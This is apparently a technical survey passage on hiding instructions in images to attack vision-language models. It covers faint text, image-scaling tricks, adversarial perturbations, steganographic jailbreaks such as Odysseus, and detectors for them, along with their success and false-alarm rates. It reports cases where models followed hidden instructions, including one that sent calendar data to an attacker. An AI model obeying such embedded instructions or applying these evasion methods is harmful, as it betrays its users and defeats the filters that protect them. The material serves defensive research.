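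It is much easier to transfer a false impression of what a picture shows. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, took 100 pairs of photographs and perturbed the first of each pair so that a model would describe the second. They computed the perturbations on eight open encoders, with a limit of 16 levels. They chose where to concentrate the changes by covering different regions of the picture and observing how a model's description changed. One version of the attack used an open model for this step and never contacted the target, while the other queried the target itself 121 times per picture. The table compares both versions with two earlier attacks.

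| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| New attack, target never queried | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| New attack, target queried | 97% | 85% | 70% |

These rates depend on a generous definition of success: an AI judge compared the description of the perturbed picture with that of the intended one, and a similarity of 0.3 out of 1 was enough. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also chose three keywords for each intended picture. With their two versions, between 73% and 91% of descriptions matched at least one keyword, but only 10% to 22% matched all three. The models often described the general subject that the attacker wanted but missed the details. Success was also lower with smaller perturbations. GPT-5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

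Changes to an image's apparent content transfer between models much better than hidden instructions do. Most encoders learn from similar collections of pictures, many of them captioned, so they probably represent a parrot or a rusty boat in similar ways. A change that pushes several open encoders towards "boat" is therefore likely to push an unknown one the same way. An instruction must also pass through the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder, and these differ more from one system to the next. Bailey and colleagues make a related distinction between changing the data in an image and hiding instructions in it, and warn that methods for the first do not simply carry over to the second.

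The gap may be narrowing. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation*, computed perturbations that change how a model interprets the user's request as well as the picture. They targeted the middle layers of the language model, where they found that the request and the picture are combined (layers 13 to 15 in MiniGPT-4). The last layers mostly put an already determined response into words. Without access to the target's weights, the attack made models carry out the attacker's task in 66% of cases, about 49 percentage points above the average for four earlier attacks. But it assumes that the attacker knows the user's exact question. A stranger who posts a picture online rarely does, though they could come close for routine requests such as "Describe this image".

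An image can do harm without containing any instruction if it misleads the model. When an agent buys things for its user, for example, an attacker may only need to make one product look like another to the model.

### Text in almost the same colour as its background

An attacker can write an instruction into a picture in faint text, close in colour to the background, without needing gradients or a copy of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that this didn't work on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA or InstructBLIP, which failed to read even black words on white. Newer models read documents and small labels well because their users need that, so they can also read an attacker's text.

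Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, measured how much contrast such text needs. They placed instructions in everyday photographs and sent each picture five times to GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model. An attack succeeded if the model gave the attacker's chosen output instead of describing the picture. With bright purple text, twelve differently worded instructions succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. Shrinking the text sharply reduced the success rate, to 38% at the largest of five small sizes and to zero at the smallest.

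They then tried to hide the text by colour. The best method chose a large, even region of the photograph, calculated its average colour and wrote all the letters in that colour, slightly brightened. The following success rates are for the same instruction at three levels of contrast:

| Brightening, in levels out of 255 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18% |
| 15 | 52% |
| 20 | 64% |

Methods that hid the text better succeeded less often, so attackers must accept more visible text to succeed more often. Success peaked at 25% when each letter took the colour of the small patch behind it, and at 10% when the text blended into the photograph pixel by pixel. The wording also affected success. At a brightening of 20 levels, two shorter instructions succeeded 35% and 41% of the time, and combining them raised the rate to 64%.

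How visible is text that is 20 levels brighter than its surroundings? Nagaraja and colleagues describe their prompts as nearly invisible but report no test with human viewers. Some arithmetic suggests caution. On a typical screen the light from a pixel grows roughly with the power 2.2 of its value, so a letter at 120 on a background of 100 gives off

(120 / 100)^2.2 ≈ 1.5

times as much light. People can see far smaller differences between large, plain areas. Such text would be legible on a smooth wall to anyone who looked closely, and the attack depends on small letters, texture and a user who doesn't examine the picture.

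The 64% may also overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the model received only the picture, without a user's question to answer instead of the hidden instruction. But GPT-4-turbo is several generations old, and newer models that process pictures at higher resolution may read smaller and fainter text.

### Why a text recogniser can miss what a VLM reads

Traditional character-recognition programs, an obvious tool for finding hidden text, can miss it because they first convert each picture to pure black and white. If the dividing line is at 128, a wall with a brightness of 60 and letters with a brightness of 80 both become black, and the text is lost before recognition begins.

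A vision encoder has no such step. It receives the actual colour values and can combine many weak differences. Suppose the wall has random noise of about 10 levels per pixel and one stroke of a letter covers 50 pixels. Averaging over the stroke reduces the random error to 10/√50 ≈ 1.4 levels. A stroke 20 levels brighter than the wall therefore stands out by 14 times the error, and one 5 levels brighter by about 3.5 times. People are also good at this kind of averaging, which is another reason to doubt that the text is invisible.

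Only some programs have this weakness. Many newer recognisers set the threshold separately for each part of the picture or use neural networks. Any program that keeps the difference between text and background can in principle read the text as well as the VLM does. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest character recognition as a defence but did not test it against their own pictures.

Hidden instructions do not need to be faint if nobody looks at the image. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, printed instructions on ordinary objects such as posters and bags, in plain view of a model's camera. The attacker did not know what the user would ask. They report success rates of 70% to 98% across ten models in simulated surroundings. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, the rate stayed above 80% despite changes in distance and lighting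 and some motion blur. Passers-by can read such a poster but have no reason to take it for a command, and the vehicle's user may never see it. Similarly, a user may never see the instructions in screenshots that an agent takes while the user does something else.

### Text that appears only after shrinking

Faint text has to be legible to the model but hard for a person to read, even though both see the same image. Image-scaling attacks avoid this trade-off because many services shrink large images before they reach the model, and the shrunken version can contain text that is practically absent from the original image the person sees.

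The simplest case is nearest-neighbour scaling, which keeps some pixels and ignores the rest. A service that reduces a 2048 × 2048 pixel image to 512 × 512 keeps one pixel from each 4 × 4 block. An attacker who changes only those pixels, one in sixteen of the original, controls the whole image the model receives.

Suppose that a block belongs to a light grey area with a value of 200, and the attacker sets its one important pixel to 100. At normal viewing distance, the eye blends the sixteen pixels into an average:

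(15 × 200 + 100) / 16 = 193.75

The person sees a change of about six levels, while the model receives a change of 100. Letters drawn this way can therefore be dark and clear to the model but barely noticeable in the original. If the service averaged all sixteen pixels instead, the model would also receive about 194, and the attacker would be left with ordinary faint text.

Most services use methods between these two extremes. Bilinear and bicubic scaling calculate each new pixel from several old ones, giving some more weight than others. An attacker can concentrate the changes on the pixels with the most weight, and small spots of extra brightness attract little attention in a dark part of the picture.

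Researchers first used image scaling against older vision systems with a fixed input size, to evade classifiers or tamper with their training data. In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits reported in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that it had used the technique for prompt injection against commercial products. The post lists the Gemini CLI (Google's command-line tool for its models), Gemini's web interface and programming interface, Google's development platform Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI agent from another company.

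In their most serious demonstration, a user gave the Gemini CLI a harmless-looking picture. The hidden text in the shrunken version led the model to send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. This worked because the researchers had connected the model to Zapier, a service that links apps, with a default configuration that approved every tool call without asking the user.

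These findings are Trail of Bits' own, and the company gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how often the attack works. The attack also takes preparation. Software libraries implement the same scaling method differently, so the researchers had to send each product test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, to find out how it shrinks images. A picture made for one product may therefore fail on another, or on the same product after an update.

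Trail of Bits recommends that services limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a service must shrink them, it should show the user the version that the model receives. Vertex AI Studio displayed the original instead. Trail of Bits advises against just choosing the scaling method that looks least vulnerable, since these attacks can also work on methods other than the three common ones.

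Newer models that accept large images at full size are less exposed to scaling attacks, but they preserve small perturbations and faint text that shrinking might have blurred.

### Why steganalysis was not built for these cases

Steganalysis looks for the traces that a hiding program leaves in an image's noise, and faint text hardly changes the statistics that detectors use. If an attacker writes letters with a pixel value of 120 on a wall with values of about 100, the letters don't even out the counts of paired values such as 100 and 101, so the chi-square test finds nothing. A rich-model classifier can predict the pixels inside an evenly coloured letter almost perfectly, and the letter's border is an edge like the thousands in any photograph. A caption or a shop's logo would give the classifier much the same result.

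The perturbed pictures that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy made have a PSNR of about 30 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 8 levels, about eleven times that of full LSB hiding. A steganalysis network trained on such pictures would probably detect them well, but it would need examples made by the same attack. A detector trained on one hiding network's images classified almost all of another's as clean, and there is little reason to expect better here. Film grain, filters and cheap cameras also add noise of this size to innocent pictures, so a detector that flagged strong noise in general would raise many false alarms.

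Another limit of steganalysis is that it estimates only whether a picture contains a hidden message, while a VLM's defender needs to know what the picture will make the model do. A photographer's invisible watermark counts as a hidden message, but an instruction printed on a poster does not, even though it can take over a model. An adversarial perturbation may also affect the model without containing any message that someone could extract and read.

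A defender can check for a scaling attack by running the image through the service's own scaling program, which produces exactly the picture that the model will receive. If text appears in that picture that is missing from the original, the defender doesn't need to analyse the pixels further. A statistical test could also be designed to look for the changed pixels, since they sit at regular intervals in the original.

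## Hidden messages that a program must decode for the model

Perturbations and faint text work because a model's vision encoder responds to them directly. Steganographers, however, have always hidden messages for someone with an extraction program and usually a key. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 nevertheless report steganographic attacks on vision-language models. How much danger they demonstrate depends on what decoded the hidden message in each experiment.

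### Pathade's claim that models decode on their own

According to Pathade, an independent researcher who published a preprint in July 2025, VLMs can extract and follow hidden prompts while they process an image in the normal way, with no separate decoder. He hid short prompts in photographs and business documents using three methods:

- LSB hiding that picks the pixels with a secret key and uses up to three of the lowest bits in busy areas (success rate 18.9%)
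- changes to the coefficients of 8 × 8 pixel blocks, the kind of data in which JPEG tools hide messages (22.7%)
- a neural network that he trained to hide prompts (31.8%)

The overall rate was 24.3%, but the three commercial models followed the hidden prompts about half as often as the open ones.

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.8% |
| GPT-4V | 16.2% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 18.3% |
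| BLIP-2 | 28.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 31.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13 billion parameters) | 34.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 36.8% |

These models are all several generations old. Success also fell as prompts got longer, from 31.2% for prompts of 5 to 10 tokens to 9.4% for those of 26 to 30.

### Could an encoder read the bits?

Ordinary training does little to teach an encoder to read hidden bits, and Pathade's LSB version makes this harder by using a secret key to choose which colour values carry the prompt and in what order. A prompt of 30 tokens has about 120 characters, or 960 bits, while the smallest test images, at 256 × 256 pixels, have 196,608 colour values. Pathade describes no way for the encoder to get the key.

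His explanation is that attention, which an encoder uses to combine information from different patches, can spread a change in one patch to the others. That is true of any change to an image, and it doesn't explain how bits become words.

The survival tests are also hard to reconcile with decoding. After three rounds of compression, noise and rescaling, attacks using the LSB images still succeeded 11.2% of the time, more than half the original rate. Those operations overwrite the lowest bits of most pixels, so even an extraction program with the right key would return gibberish. The model is therefore probably responding to something other than the hidden text.

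The altered images may simply disturb the model. Pathade used software to check each answer for keywords and meaning similar to the hidden prompt's, and the mildest of his three grades of success is a "subtle influence". He also hid harmless control prompts, which produced false positives only 2.1% of the time. This is evidence against pure disturbance, though he doesn't explain what a false positive is when the hidden prompt is harmless. A replication could settle the matter by hiding the same bits in scrambled order. This would damage the image equally but remove the instruction, so a model that really reads the prompt should stop following it.

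The result for the neural network is more believable. Pathade trained it against the internal features of the target models, which is similar to searching for an adversarial perturbation. His images have an average PSNR of 38.4 dB, so a typical colour value changed by about three levels. In tests by Bailey and colleagues, computed perturbations of LLaVA's input failed at a limit of two levels and mostly worked at four. Changes of this size may therefore be enough to steer an open model even when there is no message to decode. This explanation is weaker for the commercial models, because their internal features are not public.

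Simple LSB hiding would have changed the images far less. Storing 960 bits changes about 480 values by one level, which gives a PSNR of about 74 dB even in the smallest image. The average image in the study contains nearly 4,000 times as much squared error. The other two methods need stronger changes, which may explain much of the difference, but Pathade reports only one average for all the images.

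### Figures that do not fit together

Pathade's main method combines all three techniques, and it should be at least as good as the best of them. It scored 24.3%, well below the 31.8% for the neural network alone. The formula for the combination suggests why:

stego image = α · (LSB version) + β · (coefficient version) + γ · (neural version)

The weights add up to 1, and for photographs they are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, so the most successful method counts least. Each version also carries a different part of the prompt. Blending can even erase the LSB part. If the LSB version raises a value from 200 to 201 and the other versions leave it at 200, the blend is

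0.45 × 201 + 0.55 × 200 = 200.45

which rounds back to 200. Pathade writes of "synergistic effects" between the methods, but his numbers show the opposite. It is also possible that 24.3% is not a separate measurement of the combination, since the plain average of the three methods is 24.5%.

In another test, 150 people tried to tell altered images from originals and were right 54.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.4% to 57.0%). Pathade calls this no different from guessing and gives a p-value of 0.089, the probability of a result at least this far from 50% if everyone had guessed. But that p-value contradicts the interval, which excludes 50%. The interval implies a standard error of about 1.4 points (2.8 / 1.96), which puts the result about 2.9 standard errors above guessing and gives a p-value of about 0.003. For a p-value of 0.089, the interval would have to run from about 49% to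 59%. The effect is small in any case, since people would score 54.2% if they noticed the change in about 8% of the pairs and guessed the rest.

Instructions written visibly across the image succeeded only 8.2% of the time, a third of the rate for the invisible ones. It is hard to see why a model would follow an instruction more often when it can barely detect it. By contrast, Nagaraja and colleagues wrote their instructions in bright purple and had success rates of 73% to 100% on GPT-4-turbo.

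Pathade's detection results are just as hard to interpret. Three statistical tests, including the chi-square test and RS analysis, detected between 34.7% and 41.2% of the images. Neural detectors scored 58.3% on the neural method, 52.7% on the coefficient method and 48.1% on LSB hiding. He calls the neural figures "detection accuracy" but doesn't report what share of clean images the same detectors flagged. If accuracy means the share of correct verdicts on equal numbers of clean and altered images, 48.1% is worse than chance. If it means recall, the detectors found about half the attacks, with an unknown false-alarm rate.

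Elsewhere in the paper, a chi-square test at the 5% significance level finds nothing unusual in 94.7% of the altered images. It flags the other 5.3%, about as many as it would if all the images were clean. The other chi-square test may have detected 34.7% because it used a looser threshold, which would make its false-positive rate even more important.

Pathade also proposes a defence in four layers (filtering the image, statistical tests, a neural detector and monitoring the model's answers) that would prevent 73.4% of successful attacks. He derives this figure from a formula. On their own, the layers prevent 23.7%, 18.9%, 32.1% and 28.4%, so if they worked independently, together they would prevent

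1 − 0.763 × 0.811 × 0.679 × 0.716 ≈ 70%

He writes that the layers overlap, which should make the total lower than 70%, not higher.

With so many inconsistencies, the study is weak evidence that VLMs can read messages hidden by classical methods. It is somewhat better evidence that small changes can influence open models, which the work on perturbations had already shown.

### Asking the model to decode

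Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Jailbreak Attacks via Cross-Modal Information Concealment on Vision-Language Models*, also used LSB hiding, but their attacker is the user. In the text sent with the image, the user asks the model to recover the hidden message, so the model is at least told that one exists.

An AI judge scored each answer, and an attack counted as successful if an answer got the top score within five attempts. Across three collections of harmful requests, the success rate was 81% to 96% on GPT-4o, 93% to 95% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 63% to 66% on the open model Qwen2.5-VL.

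These rates are surprisingly high, since the encoder should not be able to read the hidden message. Wang and colleagues attribute the decoding to the model's ability to reason across text and images, and their method has no separate decoding program. In one of their examples, GPT-4o had to find a hidden three-letter word and first answered with nonsense characters and irrelevant fragments of code. The model may have been trying to write a decoder, but it could not get the bits from a program it cannot run.

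Their experiments do not rule out that the model inferred the request from the accompanying text instead of decoding the hidden message. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, success fell from 95% to 4% when they removed both the hidden message and the specially written text, so the test can't separate their effects. Sending the same text with an untouched image would test this, since success would mean the model didn't need the hidden message. The text is a rewritten form of the harmful request, and after each failure another model that knows the request revises it, so it could contain hints. Success was still 82% without these revisions, so most of the hints would have to come from the first version.

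This uncertainty affects which defence would work. If the service ran a decoding program in the background, restricting that program would stop the attack. If the attack succeeded because of hints in the text, the image is a distraction and the text filters need improving.

### How well detectors found Odysseus

Odysseus, an attack that Li and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, hid forbidden requests and the models' replies inside images, where the content filters of commercial systems did not find them. The attacker trained a neural network to hide and extract the messages, and the system ran it as a tool.

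The researchers' detection tests are more useful to a defender than the attack. They used three detectors, which were Xu-Net, Yedroudj-Net and the critic from Odysseus's own training, which tries to tell clean images from altered ones. They trained the detectors on 6,000 stego images and the matching covers. The stego images came in equal numbers from six older methods: LSB hiding, HUGO, F5, J-UNIWARD, HiDDeN and SteganoGAN. They then tested the detectors on Odysseus images, which none of the detectors had been trained on.

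The results give precision and recall but no false-positive rate. If the test contained as many clean images as stego images, the missing figure follows from the other two:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu-Net | 0.508 | 97.4% | 94% |
| Yedroudj-Net | 0.700 | 33.1% | 14% |
| Odysseus's own critic | 0.369 | 11.8% | 20% |

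Xu-Net has a recall of 97.4%, but it flags nearly everything and would be right about 52% of the time. Yedroudj-Net does better, with about 59% correct, but it would be useless on a large platform. Among a million uploads with 100 Odysseus images, it would catch 33 of them and wrongly flag about 142,000 clean images. The critic, unsurprisingly, flags clean images more often than altered ones, because Li and colleagues trained the hiding network to get past it.

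These figures show that detectors trained on other hiding methods fail to recognise Odysseus, which does not establish that it is hard to detect. Li and colleagues suspect that the patterns Odysseus leaves differ too much from those in the training data. The training set was also small, with 1,000 images per method, whereas Tang and colleagues used 150,000 images to train a detector on a single method.

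A platform could also train a detector on its own Odysseus images, because Li and colleagues have published their code. The hiding network follows the design of HiDDeN, which SRNet detected almost perfectly when it had examples from the same trained copy. Detection would be harder if the attacker trained a fresh copy, as Zhu and colleagues found with HiDDeN. However, they tested images made without the noise layer that makes a payload robust. A payload that has to survive damage needs stronger changes, which are usually easier to detect.

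### How much Odysseus changes an image

Li and colleagues describe their images as visually indistinguishable from the originals and report a PSNR of 68.6 dB and an SSIM of 0.84. These two figures do not belong together. A PSNR of 68.6 dB means

MSE = 65,025 / 10^6.86 ≈ 0.009

which is what one would get by changing one colour value in 110 by a single level. Full LSB hiding causes more than fifty times as much squared error and still barely affects the structure of a picture, so with so little change the SSIM should be almost exactly 1. An SSIM of 0.84 indicates a clear difference.

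The most likely explanation is a scaling error. Neural networks usually work with colour values between 0 and 1 or between −1 and 1, while the PSNR formula for ordinary images assumes a maximum of 255. Measuring the error on the smaller scale but using 255 in the formula makes the PSNR far too high. Correcting for this would lower it to about 20 dB for values between 0 and 1, or about 26 dB for values between −1 and 1. The typical change would then be 24 or 12 levels, respectively, which many people would notice in a clear sky.

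The results for other attacks support this inference. Li and colleagues report a PSNR of about 61 dB and an SSIM of only 0.45 for three rival perturbation methods, an equally implausible combination. The same mistake would explain all four results. If they made it, Odysseus alters its images much more than its reported PSNR suggests, and a detector trained on examples should have a good chance of finding them.

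### What survives when someone alters the image

Services may resize or compress an image before the tool receives it, so Odysseus stores the message in three images at once and adds check bits that can correct single errors. Li and colleagues tested the decoder on images altered in ways such as cropping, resizing, shifting the colours, adding noise and blanking out random patches. Even at the strongest settings, it recovered about 92% to 100% of the characters after any one of these alterations. It recovered more than 97% after median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood and removes many fine changes.

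Several alterations in a row did much more damage:

| Alterations in a row | Bits recovered | Characters recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 72% |
| 2 | 92% | 48% |
| 3 | 91% | 40% |

Character accuracy is lower than bit accuracy because each character needs eight correct bits. If errors were independent, 91% bit accuracy would give 0.91⁸ ≈ 47% character accuracy, not far from the 40% measured. The 72% after one alteration is well below the 92% to 100% from the other test, and Li and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have used the extra copies in only one of the tests.

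How much damage a message can withstand also depends on its content. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the characters in some encoded requests, the models still recovered between 93% and 100% of the words. A language model can guess a misspelt word from its context, so an instruction in English can still work despite errors that would ruin a computer program or an encrypted file. But with 40% of the characters corrupted, the model probably has too little context left to guess from.

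Li and colleagues also ran the images and text through OpenAI's moderation service, which flagged none of them. Four programs that look for toxic text in the output found nothing either, because the text stayed encoded throughout. These filters can recognise harmful content only after it has been decoded.

### When the victim's own software does the decoding

An attacker who is not the user normally can't install a decoding tool, but the victim may already have one. *Hiding in Plain Floats* (June 2026) describes an attack that hid text in long lists of numbers that looked like settings for computer-generated sound or terrain. In the test system, a fixed program converted such files into readable reports, which a language model then summarised. The attacker controlled only the numbers, but the program recovered the hidden text as part of its routine work and put it into the report.

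The hidden text was a harmless marker, such as a false quality grade. The researchers ran 14,400 trials with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared several ways of storing and displaying the same text. Their strongest text defence used classifiers to check both the original file and the finished report. It blocked every attack when the file contained the text in plain English. But when the text was hidden in the numbers and appeared in the report as a technical dump broken into short lines, the marker reached the model's output 94.3% of the time.

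Both disguises were necessary because the classifiers caught the text if either the file or the report was left undisguised. The classifiers had learned the exact wording of the attacks, but that wording never appeared in their input when both were disguised, so better training on text would not have helped much.

The 94.3% figure includes cases in which the model only quoted the marker, even if it refused to act on it. Under a stricter definition, the success rate was 82% for planting the false grade, 65% for inserting a false configuration entry and 29% for making the model begin its answer as the attacker wanted.

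When the researchers blocked any report containing this kind of technical dump, the attack's success rate fell from 95.6% to 0%, and the models still completed all their normal tasks. An attacker could use another format, so the researchers recommend checking the numbers before the program converts them. In this case, the numbers did not form the valid pattern that their labels indicated. The researchers built the test system themselves and do not claim that commercial products work exactly this way. An image service would face a similar risk if it copied embedded captions or decoded watermarks into the text that a model receives.

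### What every tool-decoded attack needs

A tool-decoded payload does nothing unless four conditions hold. A program must exist that can extract it, someone must supply that program, the system must be allowed to run it, and the image must arrive with few enough changes. The attacks met these conditions in different ways:

| Attack | Decoder | Supplied by | Allowed by | Damage tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
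| Odysseus | Trained neural network | The attacker, who is also the user | The service, which accepts users' own tools | Most single alterations |
| LSB jailbreak by Wang and colleagues | Unclear | The user asks the model to decode | Unclear | Almost none, if the bits matter |
| *Hiding in Plain Floats* | Conversion program | The victim | The victim, as routine work | Small changes to the numbers |

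Pathade's study has no place in the table, because he claims that the encoder needs no decoder at all.

A jailbreaking user can meet most of the conditions without help, but a stranger has a much harder time. Suppose a stranger hides an instruction in the lowest bits of a photograph and emails it to a company, where an AI agent that can run Python code handles the mail. If the mail system compresses the photograph again, the instruction is lost. Even if the original file arrives, the agent has no reason to inspect its lowest bits.

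The stranger could use the text of the email to ask the agent to decode the picture, but that request is itself a prompt injection, in plain words that a filter can read. An agent that obeys it would probably obey other instructions in the email as well, so the attacker's only gain from hiding the message is that the filter can read the harmless-looking request but not the instructions in the picture. A second filter on the output of the decoding program could catch those instructions if the output is plain text. Both Odysseus and the attack with the lists of numbers avoided such checks by keeping the text encoded or broken up after extraction.

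Some of these conditions are becoming easier to meet. An agent that writes its own code can produce a decoder for any simple published method, so the attacker no longer has to deliver one. Services that keep original files at full size also preserve the hidden bits. Of these conditions, the defender controls permission most directly, by restricting which programs an agent may run on a file from a stranger.

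## Detecting hidden content in model inputs while attackers adapt

An operator can forbid an agent from running decoding programs on a stranger's file, but this does not stop faint text or perturbations. The operator can also place a detector in front of the model. Researchers have proposed detectors that examine the noise in the pixels, the words in the picture, the model's answers or the values inside the model, and each type misses different kinds of hidden content.

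Steganalysis networks are fast enough to run on every upload. At the speed Sun and colleagues measured for SiaStegNet, one network could check ten million images in about four hours. But such networks mostly miss hiding methods they were not trained on, and they are not designed to detect faint text.

### Reading the words in the picture

Another approach is to extract the text from an image with a text recogniser, then use a classifier to check whether it contains instructions for the model. *SnapGuard* (2026), a detector for agents that work from screenshots, uses the open-source recogniser Tesseract and needs no other model. It fixes the false-positive rate at 5% to limit disruption, but this is still high for an agent. If a task takes 20 screenshots and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

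In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) tested text recognition as a defence against an attack that adds one line of text to the top of a scanned document. The user asks an ordinary question about the document, and the attack succeeds only if the model calls the tool the attacker chose with exactly the right arguments. In the defence, a small model, GPT-5-mini, transcribes the text in the image, and the VLM receives the transcript together with the image.

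| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Transcript without the injections that GPT-5-mini detected | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning to ignore instructions found only in the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full transcript, labelled as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Removing the detected injection from the transcript helped least, probably because the image given to the VLM still contained the attacker's text. A detector protects a model only if a detection triggers a response, such as blocking the image. The tests also favoured the defences, because the researchers optimised the images against undefended models and did not adapt them afterwards.

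Recognisers often fail on faint text, but so do some VLMs. When Chen and colleagues reduced the contrast of the added line until it nearly matched the page, the attack's success rate fell to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but remained at 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A good recogniser can therefore probably read text that is clear enough for the first two models to obey, but it may miss text that Gemini obeys.

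### A detector trained on matched pages

Web pages are full of harmless instructions such as "click here" and "enter your password", and a detector has to tell these from attacks. If its clean and attacked training pages come from different places, it may learn differences in topic or layout instead. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by pairing each attacked page with an otherwise identical clean one. The collection contains 38,675 pairs, and 32,187 of the injections come from real websites.

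They trained one small detector on screenshots and another on text versions of the pages. Both minimise

L = ½ · [ E(x⁺) + E(x⁻) ] + λ · log( 1 + e^(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)) )

Here x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its twin and f is the detector's score, which should be high for attacks. E is the usual penalty for a wrong verdict on a single page. The last term, weighted by λ, is large unless the attacked page scores higher than its twin by at least the margin m. Suppose m is 1 and the detector scores the attacked page 2.0 and the twin 1.8, because both have a large "click here" button. The logarithm is then about 1.17. If the twin scores −1.0 instead, the logarithm falls to 0.13. The pages differ only in the injection, so the detector can lower this penalty only by responding to the injection.

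The test set has as many clean pages as attacked ones, so recall follows from the reported accuracy:

recall = 2 · accuracy − (1 − false-positive rate)

For the trained screenshot detector this gives 2 × 0.9336 − 0.9392 ≈ 0.93. The other models in the table had no special training, only an instruction to look for injections.

| Screenshot detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (trained on pairs) | 93% | 6.1% |
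| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12.5% |

The trained detector is clearly the best of these, but its competitors are small models, and its test pages were prepared in the same way as its training pages. The data also include only injections that appeared in both the screenshot and the text versions. The result therefore provides little evidence about detecting perturbations or text that people cannot see.

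### A second model as judge

Stronger models are better judges, at least on text. GPT-6 Astra found about 96% of the injections in the text versions of the same pages but wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4% to 5% of the clean pages but missed more than a fifth of the attacks on two of the three text versions.

*MPIDetector* (2026) reports a much lower false-positive rate on images. The detector prompts a language model to reason about the intent behind what the image shows. With each of three models as the judge, it raised no false alarms on 1,072 clean images. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.28%, because the 95% upper confidence bound after zero errors in n trials is about 3/n. The clean images were also easy, since some came from Yoga-82, a collection of pictures of yoga poses, which rarely contain anything that looks like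 a command.

*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) sorts false alarms from such guardrails into two types. Sometimes a guardrail flags an ordinary part of the interface. More often, it correctly quotes text that someone has added to the page but doesn't check what the text instructs. A guardrail that flags any added text will block many harmless banners and notes.

A separate check for injections can be useful even when the same model does both the check and the task, because recognising an attack when asked about it is evidently easier than resisting it during a task. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on the attacked pages and, in a separate test, asked them whether the pages contained an injection. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged it in the other test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of the pages,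 and GPT-5.5 did so on 2%.

### Comparing answers and looking inside the model

A defender can also give the model several altered copies of an image and see whether its answers agree. Many hidden instructions depend on fine detail, so a slightly blurred copy may lose the instruction but keep the picture's ordinary content. *Anomalous Value Erasure with Response Testing against Visual Prompt Injection* (*AVERT*, 2026) also relies on testing responses.

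The experiments in *Repeat-After-Me* give a rough idea of what such a comparison could catch. Chen and colleagues halved the resolution of 100 attack images per model and enlarged them again. On GPT-5.5, the number of successful attacks fell from 47 to 4, so a defender who compared the tool calls for the two copies would have detected at least 43 of the 47 working attacks, or 91%. The number fell from 47 to 25 on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85 to 57 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which guarantees detection of only 47% and 33% of the working attacks. The comparison misses any attack that works on both copies, because the answers agree.

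Answers can also differ between copies of a harmless image. Language models often word the same answer differently from one run to the next, and blurring a scanned form can make a figure unreadable. Comparing only tool calls solves the wording problem but not the blurring problem, and every extra copy requires another run of the model.

Probes, which are small classifiers trained on the values inside a model, avoid these extra runs. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, used probes on language models that an attacker had trained to take secrets from their prompts and hide them in ordinary-looking answers. Probes on the later layers recovered the secrets with up to 33% higher accuracy than in untampered models. A probe in a VLM might similarly reveal that the model is treating part of a picture as an instruction. But the experiment tested tampered models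 with text outputs, so it is weak evidence that a probe would catch a malicious image given to an untampered model.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose that a platform receives ten million images, 100 of which contain an attack, and that its detector has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the 9,999,900 clean images, which is 99,999. If p is the share of bad images, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

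precision = r·p / ( r·p + f·(1 − p) ) = 90 / (90 + 99,999) ≈ 0.09%

Only one alarm in about 1,100 flags a real attack. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each alarm would need more than 800 hours to find the 90 attacks.

The false-positive rate matters far more than the recall, because raising the recall to 100% would add only ten correct alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 90 / 9,999,900, or about nine in a million. The published detectors have far higher rates. The next table applies their false-positive rates to ten million clean inputs, although some of the rates come from tests on web pages instead of images.

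| Detector | False-positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra as judge, text | 14–15% | 1.4–1.5 million |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshots | 6.1% | 608,000 |
| SnapGuard, screenshots | 5% | 500,000 |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 1.35% | 135,000 |
| MPIDetector, images | 0% measured, up to 0.28% | up to 28,000 |

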